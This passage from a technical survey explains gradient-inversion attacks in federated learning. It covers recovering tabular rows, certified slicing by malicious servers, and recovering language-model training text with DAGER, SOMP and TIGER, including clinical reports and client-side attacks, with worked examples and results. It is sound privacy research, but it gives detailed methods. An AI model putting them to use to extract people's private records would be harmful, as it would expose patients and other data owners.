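This effect complicates comparisons between protocols. Suppose a client has 3,200 rows and uses batches of 32. One FedSGD round uses 32 rows, while one FedAvg round with a single pass uses all 3,200. After the same number of rounds, the FedAvg model has had a hundred times as much training, so it might resist an attack for that reason alone. Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues therefore compare the protocols after the models have processed the same amount of client data.

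### How the model affects leakage

The choice of model matters as much as the batch size. Vero and colleagues attacked five models with batches of 32 rows from ADULT, where random guesses get 58.0% of the cells right. The comparison favoured GradInversion, the image attack of Yin and colleagues, because it received the batch-normalisation statistics and the table gives only its best result over many settings.

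| Model | TabLeak | Geiping and colleagues' search | GradInversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44.5% | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 79.3% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| Three layers of 400 neurons | 89.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Convolutional network | 83.7% | 43.4% | 72.8% |
| Network with skip connections | 71.4% | 61.7% | 67.6% |

On the largest fully connected network, the three attacks were almost equally successful, so TabLeak's refinements matter mainly when the gradient contains less information. On logistic regression, only the attack with extra information beat random guessing, by three points.

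Logistic regression is hard to attack when a batch has many rows. Its gradient has one number for each encoded column and one for the bias, but a batch of 32 rows has about 32 times as many unknowns, so many different batches fit the gradient equally well. If the batch has only one row, the model offers no protection, because dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives that row exactly. The cancer registries in the study by Wiqvist and colleagues used logistic regression.

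Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues found that FT-Transformer was consistently harder to invert than models that take one-hot categories (lists of zeros with a single 1). FT-Transformer is a network for tables that first converts every column into a learned list of numbers. They also varied the width, depth, activation function, normalisation and dropout of ordinary fully connected networks, and found that leakage differed substantially among them. A federation can therefore reduce its exposure through its choice of model, but only against attacks people have already tried. FedLeak, for example, made deeper image networks easier to invert.

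In the TabLeak tests, adding noise defended against the attack with little loss of model accuracy. When clients added Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.01 to their gradients, the attack's score fell to 58.0%, the same as random guessing, while the model's accuracy dropped only from 84.6% to 84.4%. At a scale of 0.1, the attack scored 41.3%, and the model still reached 84.1%. If "scale" means standard deviation, this is the same amount of noise that lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 31 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Predicting one of two outcomes from a census row seems to tolerate noise much better than telling 100 kinds of object apart. But the clients didn't clip their gradients, so the noise provided no formal privacy guarantee, and smaller batches needed more noise. The attack also didn't adapt to the noise, unlike Wu and colleagues' attack on images.

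### Slicing the data with parallel planes

An active server can come close to proving that a recovered row is correct, instead of relying on confidence scores. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's peeling attack already checks its results by trying every possible label, but this is impossible when the model predicts a continuous quantity such as income. In April 2026 Diana and colleagues published an attack that certifies each row and also recovers continuous targets.

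The server may change the model's parameters but not its architecture. It needs to know the range of each column but does not need a sample of similar data. Clients use the parameters they receive without checking them and return one gradient per round, computed on all their rows.

As in the group's 2025 attack, the neurons in the first layer have the same weights but different biases, so their boundaries are parallel planes. With 1,000 neurons, the planes cut the data into 999 slices. The server also sets the later layers so that their neurons are always active. Each row's contribution to a neuron's gradient is then multiplied by a factor known to the server that depends only on the neuron.

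After dividing each gradient by its neuron's factor, the server subtracts the results for neighbouring planes. Rows that activate both neurons cancel, leaving the slice vector, which is a weighted sum of the rows between the two planes:

s = Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ, where βⱼ = (1/n) · ∂ℓⱼ/∂z

Here xⱼ is a row in the slice, n is the number of rows in the batch, ℓⱼ is the loss on that row, and z is the model's output. If s is zero, the slice is empty and the server can ignore it. Otherwise, the slice contains at least one row, but the server can't yet determine how many.

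The 2025 attack had no test for whether a slice held one row or several, so it kept dividing every occupied slice until the planes were a chosen distance apart. If two rows were closer together than that, it returned a mixture of them as if it were one person's row.

### Certifying that a slice holds one row

The new attack compares the slice vectors from two rounds. Suppose a slice contains two people, described by age, number of children and years in their current job. A is (30, 2, 4) and B is (50, 1, 8). In the first round, their weights β are 1 and 2, so the server obtains A + 2B = (130, 4, 20).

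For the next round, the server places another plane inside the slice and draws new random weights for the model's output layer. This changes the model's error on each person by a different factor. Say the weights are now 2 for A and 1 for B. If the new plane separates them, the server sees two vectors, (60, 4, 8) and (50, 1, 8). The old vector is half of the first plus twice the second:

½ · (60, 4, 8) + 2 · (50, 1, 8) = (130, 4, 20)

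If the plane does not separate them, the server gets only 2A + B = (110, 5, 16). No multiple of this equals (130, 4, 20), so the slice still contains more than one person, and the server divides it again.

In general, a slice passes the test if its old vector is a weighted combination of the new ones. Diana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, this happens only when every occupied part of the slice contains exactly one row. The proof requires that no row in the slice be a weighted combination of the others, so a slice can't contain more rows than there are columns. If the only columns in the example were age and number of children, any pair of numbers would be a weighted combination of (60, 4) and (50, 1), and the server would learn nothing from the test.

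Once a slice passes, the bias gradients give each person's weight, which is 2 for A. Dividing (60, 4, 8) by 2 gives (30, 2, 4). Other exact attacks use the same ratio.

The server can also work out A's target from its weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the weight is the model's error on A divided by the number of rows in the batch. With a weight of 2 and four rows, the error is 2 × 4 = 8, or 8,000 dollars if incomes are in thousands. The server then runs A through the model, and if the model predicts an income of 38,000 dollars, the true income is 30,000 dollars. For classification, the server tries each label instead. It also has to alter the last layer so that the errors for all the classes combine into a single number per row.

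### Results on 2,048 rows

Diana and colleagues tested the attack on ACS Income, a table of California census records used to predict a person's income. The network had 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's rows within 11 rounds and certified them all in round 12. It returned no false rows in this experiment.

The earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it the smallest distance between any two rows along the search direction. It was faster at first and had recovered about 1,000 correct rows after four rounds, but it had also produced about 430 false rows that the attacker couldn't distinguish from the correct ones. When its stopping distance was too large, about 8% of its results remained false no matter how long it ran.

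Exact recovery also worked on a table of house sales with only 18 columns. The new attack found every row in about ten rounds. The earlier attack, run with too large a stopping distance, found at most 1,000 rows and added about 420 false ones. Rounding errors, even in 64-bit arithmetic, prevented either attack from recovering all of the HARUS sensor records.

These results go far beyond TabLeak's recovery of 71.4% of cells in a batch of 128. But TabLeak needs only one update and works for a server that follows the protocol, whereas the attack by Diana and colleagues needs an active server and about a dozen rounds with the same client.

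FedAvg weakens the certificate because a client's first-layer parameters shift as it trains, which moves the planes from where the server put them. Diana and colleagues made the test tolerate small discrepancies and attacked a client holding 1,024 ACS Income rows for 30 rounds. The table gives the share of rows recovered, with the number of local steps per round in brackets.

| Passes over the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
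|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% (8) | 78% (4) | 78% (2) |
| 2 | 41% (16) | 63% (8) | 84% (4) |
| 3 | 32% (24) | 51% (12) | 74% (6) |
| 5 | 25% (40) | 39% (20) | 53% (10) |

Recovery depends mostly on the number of steps, so larger batches, which mean fewer steps, help the attacker here, as they sometimes did for images. Between 3% and 20% of the rows the attack returned were false, so under FedAvg, passing the test is strong evidence that a row is real, but not proof. The clients' learning rate was only 0.0001, and a higher rate would move the planes further.

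A client that inspected the model could probably notice the identical weights in the first layer. Diana and colleagues did not test the attack against differential privacy or secure aggregation. The noise added by differential privacy would probably disrupt the attack's test for exact agreement. Secure aggregation might help less, because the server could slice the clients' summed gradient as if it came from one large batch, if the same clients take part in every round.

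## Recovering text from a language model's gradients

In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) showed that a passive server can often recover whole batches of a client's text word for word from its gradient. The server has a copy of the language model's vocabulary, which is finite, so it can test every token against the gradient. Text had long seemed safer than images because attacks that rely on gradual adjustment work poorly when each position can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. The categorical columns of a table are similar, but have only a handful of possible values.

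### Why gradual adjustment fails on words

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Gradient matching adjusts these numbers, as Zhu and colleagues did with BERT, and then replaces each result with the nearest embedding in the table. Picking the wrong neighbour can turn 40 into 400. Word order causes more trouble. If two words are in each other's places, the search has to change both embeddings gradually to swap them back. Partway through, the embeddings are blends that match no word and usually fit the gradient worse, so the search gets stuck. The attacker may then recover every word of "Ana owes Ben 40 dollars" but read it as "Ben owes Ana 40 dollars".

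TAG (Deng and colleagues, 2021) was an early attack on transformer language models. It uses the same search as Zhu and colleagues but measures the mismatch between gradients by absolute as well as squared differences. LAMP (Balunović and colleagues, 2022) alternates this kind of search with steps that swap or move tokens, and uses a separate language model to pick the order that reads most like natural text.

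Petrov and colleagues ran both attacks on CoLA, a collection of short English sentences. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Attack | ROUGE-1, one sentence | ROUGE-2, one sentence | ROUGE-1, batch of 8 | ROUGE-2, batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TAG | 78.9 | 10.3 | 45.9 | 3.9 |
| BERT | LAMP | 89.6 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-2 | TAG | 7.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 | LAMP | 73.3 | 43.3 | 8.9 | 1.9 |

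On BERT, TAG found most of the words in a single sentence but few of its word pairs. LAMP was much better at word order, but neither attack recovered much from eight sentences on GPT-2.

FILM, an attack that Gupta and colleagues published in 2022, relies on the language model itself to help rebuild the text. Petrov and colleagues point out that the attack needs the gradient of the embedding table and a model that has partly memorised the client's data, and that this memorisation takes many training updates.

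Wang and Li argue in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that even LAMP's results overstate what it would achieve in practice, because its code computed the client's gradient with dropout switched off. Dropout sets a random selection of values inside the model to zero during training, and the server can't know which ones. With a typical dropout rate of 10%, LAMP's ROUGE-1 on a sentence from a film review fell from 65 to 47, and its ROUGE-2 from 8 to 0. In another test, LAMP recovered the sentence "julie felt hot" perfectly from one gradient but recovered none of its words from a FedAvg update.

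Wang and Li concluded that gradient leakage poses minimal threats to large language models. But they tested only LAMP, mostly on single examples.

### Testing every token

Modern language models are transformers, which pass the embeddings through a stack of attention layers. Each layer multiplies every embedding by several weight matrices, and the attack needs the gradient of only one of them, W. Let Z contain the embeddings of the whole batch, one row per token, and let Q = ZW be the result of the multiplication. The gradient is then

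∂ℓ/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Q

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in Z, so it lies in their span, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. The server does not know the weights, which come from ∂ℓ/∂Q. But the columns have exactly the same span as the embeddings if the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has dimensions and no token's row in ∂ℓ/∂Q is a linear combination of the others. The server can then check, for any token in the vocabulary, whether its embedding lies in the span of the columns.

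Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and the vocabulary includes "two" = (1, 0, 1), "cancer" = (0, 1, 1) and "four" = (1, 1, 0). The client's batch contains "two" and "cancer". The three columns of the gradient might be:

- 2 · two + cancer = (2, 1, 3)
- two − cancer = (1, −1, 0)
- 3 · cancer = (0, 3, 3)

The server receives only the vectors on the right. In all of them, the third number is the sum of the first two, so they lie in a plane. The embedding of "two" lies in that plane because 1 + 0 = 1, and so does the embedding of "cancer" because 0 + 1 = 1. The embedding of "four" lies outside the plane, at a distance of about 1.15, because 1 + 1 is not 0.

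This test works even though the columns mix the two tokens, whereas dividing one gradient by another in a fully connected layer requires an isolated sample. An absent token could pass only if its embedding lay in the plane, and Petrov and colleagues prove that a random vector has zero probability of doing so. Because computers round numbers, the attack accepts any embedding within a small distance of the plane.

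GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding before the first attention layer, so the server can test for "cancer" in sixth position separately from "cancer" in seventh. Models such as LLaMA-2 encode positions later, so the first test shows only which tokens occur somewhere in the batch.

### Assembling the sentences

If a batch has eight sentences, the server now has up to eight tokens for each position and must work out which ones belong to the same sentence. It uses the second attention layer, because the first has already mixed information from other tokens in the same sentence into each token's vector.

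GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 are decoders, which predict the next token, so the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The server can therefore build each sentence from left to right. Given the beginning "the patient", it appends each candidate for the third token in turn, runs the result through the first layer, and tests the new vector against the second layer's gradient. For eight sentences of 20 tokens, this takes at most 64 tests per position, or 1,280 in total. Testing every possible sentence would take 8²⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁸.

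The second layer's test also removes tokens that wrongly passed the first test. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences, the first test reduced the candidates for the opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. Adding the second test left exactly 32.

BERT is an encoder, which reads text in both directions, so the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence. The server cannot confirm the beginning of a sentence without knowing the rest, so the attack has to test complete sentences, stopping after ten million. On sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, ROUGE-2 was 100 for a single sentence, 50.1 for batches of four and 11.4 for batches of eight.

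### The token limit

Now add a third token, "stage" = (0, 0, 1), to the batch in the three-number example. "Four" now passes the test, because

two + cancer − 2 · stage = (1, 1, 0)

Every vector passes, since these three embeddings span the whole three-dimensional space. In general, b independent embeddings span b dimensions, and the whole space has d dimensions, where d is the model's hidden dimension, or the number of entries in each embedding. Once the batch holds d independent token vectors, the test accepts the whole vocabulary and the server learns nothing from it. Vectors from all the sentences in the batch count toward this limit, so a few long documents can reach it as easily as many short sentences.

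Petrov and colleagues obtained results that follow this limit closely. They did not report the share of sentences recovered exactly, so the table gives ROUGE-2, which compares word pairs.

| Model and hidden dimension | Data | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768) | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.6 |
| GPT-2 (768) | Rotten Tomatoes | 99.9 | 97.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
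| LLaMA-2 7B (4,096) | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (4,096) | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 99.7 |

CoLA sentences typically have five to nine words, so 64 of them fit within GPT-2's limit but 128 do not. Rotten Tomatoes sentences are about three times as long, so fewer than 64 reach the limit. When a batch exceeds the limit, the attacker keeps only the strongest directions in the gradient and tests against those, which is how the score of 14.6 was obtained.

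Larger models leak more text per gradient because they have larger hidden dimensions. Wang and Li found the opposite for LAMP, which did worse on GPT-2 than on the smaller BERT. The attack on LLaMA-2 was slow, taking more than two hours for each batch of 128. On GPT-2, the same attack recovered single court judgments of 512 tokens perfectly, while LAMP's ROUGE-1 on them was 10.

Updates summed over several clients reach the limit sooner, though attackers can sometimes recover text beyond it, even with many clients. With LoRA fine-tuning, the limit is the rank of the added matrices, which is usually much smaller than the hidden dimension.

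FedAvg gives less protection. The embeddings that enter the first attention layer hardly change while a client trains, so each local step adds another combination of nearly the same vectors, whose span stays almost the same. Petrov and colleagues attacked GPT-2 clients that made ten passes over 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences in batches of four, or 40 steps. ROUGE-2 was 94.7 at a learning rate of 0.0001 but 82.2 at 0.0005, because the second layer's inputs had shifted more. LAMP therefore failed on FedAvg updates because of a weakness in its search.

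Dropout may still protect some models. By default, GPT-2 applies it to the embeddings before the first attention layer, so the vectors in the gradient would no longer match any on the server's list. LLaMA-2 does not use dropout.

### Choosing sentences whose gradients add up

Several long documents in one batch are harder to separate than many short sentences, even when the token test still works. The candidate lists become long, and sentences that begin alike get mixed up. In one example from *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026), DAGER reconstructed "lack of choreography" as "lack of money", which reads just as well.

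SOMP also assumes a passive server, but it ranks candidates, whereas DAGER accepts or rejects them. An attention layer has several parallel heads, each with its own slice of the weight matrix. SOMP scores every token by how well and how consistently it fits the gradients of the individual heads, and keeps the best few thousand. It then builds candidate sentences from these tokens, preferring those that fit the second layer's gradient and to which the model assigns high probability.

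In the last stage, the attacker calculates the gradient that each candidate sentence would produce and looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the client's gradient. This is a sparse recovery problem, since there are many candidates but only a few belong to the batch. Li and Li solve it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method.

Suppose three candidates have gradients A = (4, 0, 0), B = (0, 2, 0) and C = (0, 1, 2). The client's batch contains A and B, so it sends their average, (2, 1, 0). The attacker first picks A, whose gradient is closest in direction to that average. Subtracting half of A leaves (0, 1, 0). The attacker then picks B, which points in exactly this direction, while C does so only partly. Subtracting half of B leaves zero, so the attacker rejects C even though it resembles B. Unlike peeling, the method recalculates the weights of all the chosen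 candidates after each pick, so it can partly correct an early error.

Li and Li tested the attack on GPT-J, a decoder with six billion parameters, using IMDB film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. They label their scores ROUGE-L in one place and ROUGE-2 in another, both of which take word order into account.

| Attack | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
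| DAGER | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| SOMP | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

The gap was much smaller for short sentences. On batches of 16 CoLA sentences, SOMP scored 89.7 and DAGER 84.8. The matching stage contributed most of the improvement, and removing it hurt the results more than removing any other part. SOMP also worked in other languages. With 16 reviews on a Qwen3 model, its scores ranged from 72.8 in French to 84.4 in Chinese.

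These results do not establish that SOMP overcomes the token limit. Two reviews of 512 tokens each would exceed GPT-2's limit of 768, yet in the same study DAGER still had a ROUGE-1 of 87 on GPT-2 with two reviews and 68 with eight. In DAGER's original tests, its score fell to 3 when a batch of Rotten Tomatoes sentences exceeded the limit. Either most of the reviews were far shorter than 512 tokens, or the version of DAGER that Li and Li wrote for the comparison behaved differently from the original. On FedAvg updates, with the same model, data and training settings that Petrov and colleagues used, SOMP scored about the same as DAGER.

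### Replacing the pass-or-fail test

Noise affects DAGER more than most attacks. If a client adds a little noise to the gradient, the plane in the three-number example tilts, and "two" might now lie 0.02 away from it. A test that only accepts tokens within 0.00001 of the plane would then reject "two". But "four" is more than one unit away, so an attacker can still tell from the distances which token was in the batch.

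*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of DAGER's five authors, uses the distance directly. The attacker starts with a random embedding and adjusts it to reduce its distance from the span, replacing it with the nearest token only at the end. The attacker sums the distances at the first 15 layers, so an error in one layer's span matters less. The method returns to gradual adjustment, but with an easier target than the whole gradient. For decoders, the attacker can also recover tokens one at a time, from left to right, which makes each search much smaller.

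Unlike DAGER, the attack assumes that the server knows the batch size and the length of each text. For each token, it runs 500 searches from different starting points. Because several sentences can end up with the same opening token, the attacker penalises openings it has already found. Without this penalty, ROUGE-1 in one test fell from 54.9 to 32.0.

The next table gives ROUGE-1 for texts of 16 tokens on Gemma 3, a decoder with four billion parameters.

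| Standard deviation of noise | TIGER, one text | TIGER, batch of 8 | DAGER, one text | DAGER, batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest noise level, TIGER still recovered most of a single text, but it recovered less than a fifth of the words from batches of eight. Many of those may have been common words such as "the". DAGER's zeros may be partly due to its settings, because Kalikman and colleagues kept the original distance threshold of 0.00001 for its first test.

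The team describes these as the first successful reconstructions against clients defended by differential privacy, but it added noise without clipping individual examples' gradients or calculating a privacy guarantee. Clients could also add more noise, because when the team fine-tuned Gemma 3 on a question-answering task, accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the largest amount in the attack tests.

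Storing gradients at lower precision, in a 16-bit format, had a similar effect. On batches of four, TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. Petrov and colleagues had reported DAGER scores above 99 for models with 16-bit numbers, so its failure here probably depends on the exact format and threshold.

TIGER made the most difference on encoders, where sentence-by-sentence testing is impractical. Kalikman and colleagues adjusted all the embeddings in a batch together. They also required the guessed embeddings to cover the gradient's full span, which stops the search from returning copies of one sentence. On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million parameters, ROUGE-1 for batches of 16 short texts was 60.3, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. For a single text of 256 tokens, ROUGE-1 was 64.5 but ROUGE-L was only 26.5, so the attack found many of the words but put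 them in the wrong order. The token limit still applies, because once the gradient's span fills the whole space, every embedding is at distance zero from it.

### Radiology reports and an added layer

An active server can recover text without testing the vocabulary or staying under this limit. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) inserted a layer of 1,000 neurons directly after the embedding table. Like the layer that Fowl and colleagues added for images, it uses staggered thresholds to isolate single inputs. Here each isolated input is an embedding, which the server matches to the nearest token.

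Six simulated hospitals trained a small transformer on discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and chest X-ray reports, split into 32-token pieces. The clients used no secure aggregation or differential privacy and did not inspect the model. The added layer increased the parameter count by 1.4%, so a client that checked the model's size would notice it.

The team repeated the test with three tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. RadBERT's tokenizer was built for radiology and keeps "pneumothorax" whole, whereas GPT-2's splits it into several pieces. They expected whole terms to be easier to recover, because one wrong piece would make a split term wrong. The table shows the percentage of exact reconstructions for discharge summaries.

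| Tokenizer | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7 | 46.4 | 27.3 |
| RadBERT | 70.0 | 50.8 | 28.5 |
| LLaMA-2 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 27.5 |

Batch size made a large difference, because more inputs fall between the same two thresholds when the batch is larger. The tokenizer made no statistically significant difference on any of the three kinds of report. In an earlier preprint, Parampottupadam and colleagues had concluded that the tokenizer did matter, after finding 18.1% of 1,440 clinical terms in the reconstructions with RadBERT's tokenizer, 12.5% with GPT-2's and 9.4% with LLaMA-2's. In the published version of September 2026, the share is about 75% for all three. With only five runs per setting, the experiments could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

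The absolute rates are less certain than the effect of batch size. According to the preprint, the added layer comes before the model adds position information, yet the attack restores word order from position information in the recovered embeddings. The preprint does not explain how that information gets into the embeddings.

The recovered terms included diagnoses, procedures, medications and parts of the body. In the preprint's examples, the attack recovered "cirrhosis" from a liver ultrasound report with the RadBERT and LLaMA-2 tokenizers but not with GPT-2's. It recovered "fibrosis" from a chest X-ray report with the RadBERT and GPT-2 tokenizers, and "pulmonary edema" at least in part with all three. The 75% is an upper limit that Parampottupadam and colleagues calculated over the whole collection of reports, so it does not mean that the server learned three quarters of each patient's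 diagnoses. The datasets had few names or other direct identifiers left, but a rare diagnosis or an unusual combination of procedures can still identify a patient.

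## A participant that reads other participants' text

The attacks on text described so far need a server that sees the clients' updates. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that another client can also recover private sentences word for word. The attacker follows the protocol and sees only the shared model before and after a round.

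### Earlier attacks by clients

Researchers have known since 2017 that clients can learn about one another's data, but the first attacks did not recover actual records. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) had a malicious client train an image generator against the shared model. The client adjusts the generator until the shared model assigns its pictures to the class the attacker wants, such as another client's face. The client then trains on those pictures under a false label. The victim's next update has to include finer details to separate the real class from the fake one, and the generator can copy those details. In one test, 40 honest clients each held photographs of a different person, and an attacker with no data of its own produced a recognisable face.

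This method produces a typical member of a class, which resembles the training images only if they all look alike. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that the method produces a generic female face when the classifier labels faces as male or female, which does not reveal whose photographs the clients held.

Melis and colleagues instead had the attacker subtract its own update from the change in the shared model. In many language models, the non-zero embedding entries in the remainder show which words the other clients used. To test whether a client trained on a particular review, the attacker checks whether all the review's words occur in one batch. With two participants and batches of 32 health-care reviews, 92% of the matches were correct. That fell to 62% with batches of 512, because a large batch contains most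 common words.

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) measured how much less a client learns than the server. Four participants trained an image classifier, and the attacker had to tell whether a given image was in the others' training data. An attacking client was right 72.2% of the time and a server that saw every update was right 79.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On another network, the attacking client's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

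Later attacks reconstructed the images themselves. *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) did this by gradient inversion, using a client that follows the protocol. *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei, 2023) used malicious updates, and its attack worked even when the server combined updates by rules meant to resist malicious clients.

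### Isolating the other clients' gradient

Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. The attacker's gradient is 8 and the others' are 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the average is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the server lowers the parameter from 2 to 1.6. The attacker sees both values and computes the average gradient, G = (2 − 1.6)/0.1 = 4. It then removes its own gradient, g:

R = (cG − g)/(c − 1) = (5 × 4 − 8)/4 = 3

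Here c is the number of clients, and R is the average gradient of the other four. For a language model, the attacker does the same calculation for every parameter. The calculation requires two successive models, which a phone that joins only once may never get.

The attacker can't split R by client, so it has to treat everyone else's sentences as one large batch. That batch can easily contain more tokens than the model's hidden dimension, which is DAGER's limit.

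### Confirming and subtracting sentences

The attacker first identifies the tokens the other clients used by looking for non-zero rows in the gradient of the embedding table. In Shrikanth and colleagues' standard test, four other clients each held 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attacker identified 866 of the 921 distinct tokens this way, with no false positives.

Next, the attacker builds candidate sentences by beam search. Starting from each token in turn, it tries every token as the next one, keeps the four best partial sentences and extends those again. It ranks them using the language model's probability for each continuation and the gradient of the model's output layer, which has one row per token. If "cancer" follows "the patient has" in a client's data, training moves the row for "cancer" towards the model's internal state after that phrase. The attacker can compute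 that state for its own partial sentence and compare it with the row's change. In the standard test, the full attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences. It recovered 48 without the language model's probabilities and none without the comparison.

Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker must check them. For each token in a candidate sentence, it computes the gradient that the sentence would produce at the token's embedding and compares it with the token's row in R. If the token occurs in only one of the clients' sentences, that sentence accounts for the whole row, so the gradient from a correct candidate should match the row up to a scale factor that reflects the sentence's share of the average.

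Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the candidate is "the patient has stage two cancer". The attacker predicts (2, 4) for "patient", (4, −8) for "stage" and (−8, 12) for "two", and finds (0.5, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 3) in R. Each row is a quarter of the prediction, so the attacker accepts the sentence. With "asthma" instead of "cancer", all three predictions would have been different, because the earlier words help predict the last one. The prediction for "patient" might have been (2, 3), for example, which is not a multiple of (0.5, 1).

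The embeddings in the models tested have at least 768 numbers, so a wrong sentence is extremely unlikely to match by chance. The attacker also requires at least three tokens to match with nearly the same scale factor, one of them near the end of the sentence, which rules out fragments. A second comparison, using gradients from the output of the model's first layer, must give the same factor. Because the check allows small errors, a sentence that is almost right can sometimes pass.

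A word such as "the" occurs in many sentences, so its row is a mixture that matches no single candidate. The attacker therefore subtracts the gradients of all confirmed sentences from R and starts again, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did with images. In the standard test, the first pass confirmed 51 sentences, and seven more passes added 49.

### How much text the attack recovers

Shrikanth and colleagues tested the attack on two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and on GPT-J, with six billion. The main tests combined updates from 4 to 32 other clients, each with 8 to 128 sentences. They report that the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly, with no false ones, from updates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Among the main settings, only GPT-J with 16 other clients and 1,024 sentences in total has exactly that ratio.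 If the 80.2% figure comes from that setting, the attacker recovered about 821 sentences.

Smaller updates can leak an even larger share of sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences of up to 16 tokens recovered exactly from the smaller Pythia model.

| Sentences in the update | Film reviews | Enron emails | PubMed articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| 512 | 8% | 9% | 15% |

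The attack's success depends more on the total number of sentences than on how many clients hold them. With 512 film-review sentences of up to eight tokens, it recovered 43.2% when 64 clients held eight each and 40.8% when four clients held 128 each. A few institutions using small batches would therefore be vulnerable to this attack, but a round with thousands of phones would be safe.

The "four times" figure overstates how far the attack exceeds DAGER's limit, because it treats every sentence as having the maximum length and counts repeated tokens separately. Pythia and GPT-J do not add positions to their embeddings, so a repeated token adds nothing new to the span that DAGER tests in the first layer. The standard test has up to 2,048 tokens, or 2.7 times the hidden dimension, but only 921 distinct tokens, or 1.2 times. DAGER's second test, however, does count every occurrence. The new attack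 is also limited, because its second comparison can't separate more distinct tokens than the width of the model's first MLP, the fully connected part of a transformer layer.

The 100% precision also applies only to short texts. With 32 Enron sentences on the smaller Pythia model, the attack recovered everything at maximum lengths of 16 to 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, only 80% of the sentences it accepted were real, and at 96 tokens only 66.7% were. The number of tokens in the 96-token update was also up to four times the hidden dimension. Changing one word in a long text probably has less effect on the gradients of the other words, which makes it harder to reject sentences that are almost correct.

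DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in any setting, even below DAGER's limit, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. The clients trained their models to predict the next token, so the last token of a sentence was never an input and DAGER could not recover it. The sentence then counted as a failure even if DAGER got every other token right. Shrikanth and colleagues also ran FILM on models that had not memorised any client data, and had to write their own version of SOMP. Li and Li had reported ROUGE-L scores of 92.6 for SOMP and 87.1 for DAGER on batches of 16 film-review sentences with GPT-J. The new attack still did better in almost all settings on scores that give credit for partly correct text, but its advantage was smaller than the exact-match results suggest.

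### Conditions the attack needs

Shrikanth and colleagues call their protocol FedAvg, but in the main tests each client computes one gradient from the same shared model and the server averages the gradients, which is FedSGD. They also report that recovery did not change across 20 settings with different learning rates and numbers of local steps. This is surprising, since a client that takes several steps computes the later gradients from weights the attacker never sees. The result would make sense if those weights barely changed between steps, so it is weak evidence about clients that take hundreds of steps.

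The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which divides each parameter's update by a measure of the size of its recent gradients. In the first round, this makes nearly all parameters move by the same amount, so the attacker learns little more than the sign of each gradient. An attack designed for FedAdam might do better.

The attacker also has to know the exact learning rate. In the five-client example, an attacker who believed it was 0.2 would get R = 0.5 instead of 3. This requirement is probably easy to get around, because the attacker could put a rare word in its own data that no other client uses. Only the attacker's gradient would change that word's embedding, so the attacker could use the size of the change to calculate the learning rate divided by the number of clients, which is enough to remove its own contribution.

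The type of model is a more serious restriction. Pythia and GPT-J run attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer. The first MLP therefore processes each token without its context, so the attacker can calculate its output for every token in advance, which the second comparison requires. In many other language models, including GPT-2, the MLP comes after attention, so the attacker can't use that comparison. GPT-2 also uses the same embedding table for input and output, which makes almost all of the table's gradient rows non-zero. A reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all the GPT-2 tests, of which 38 were real. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

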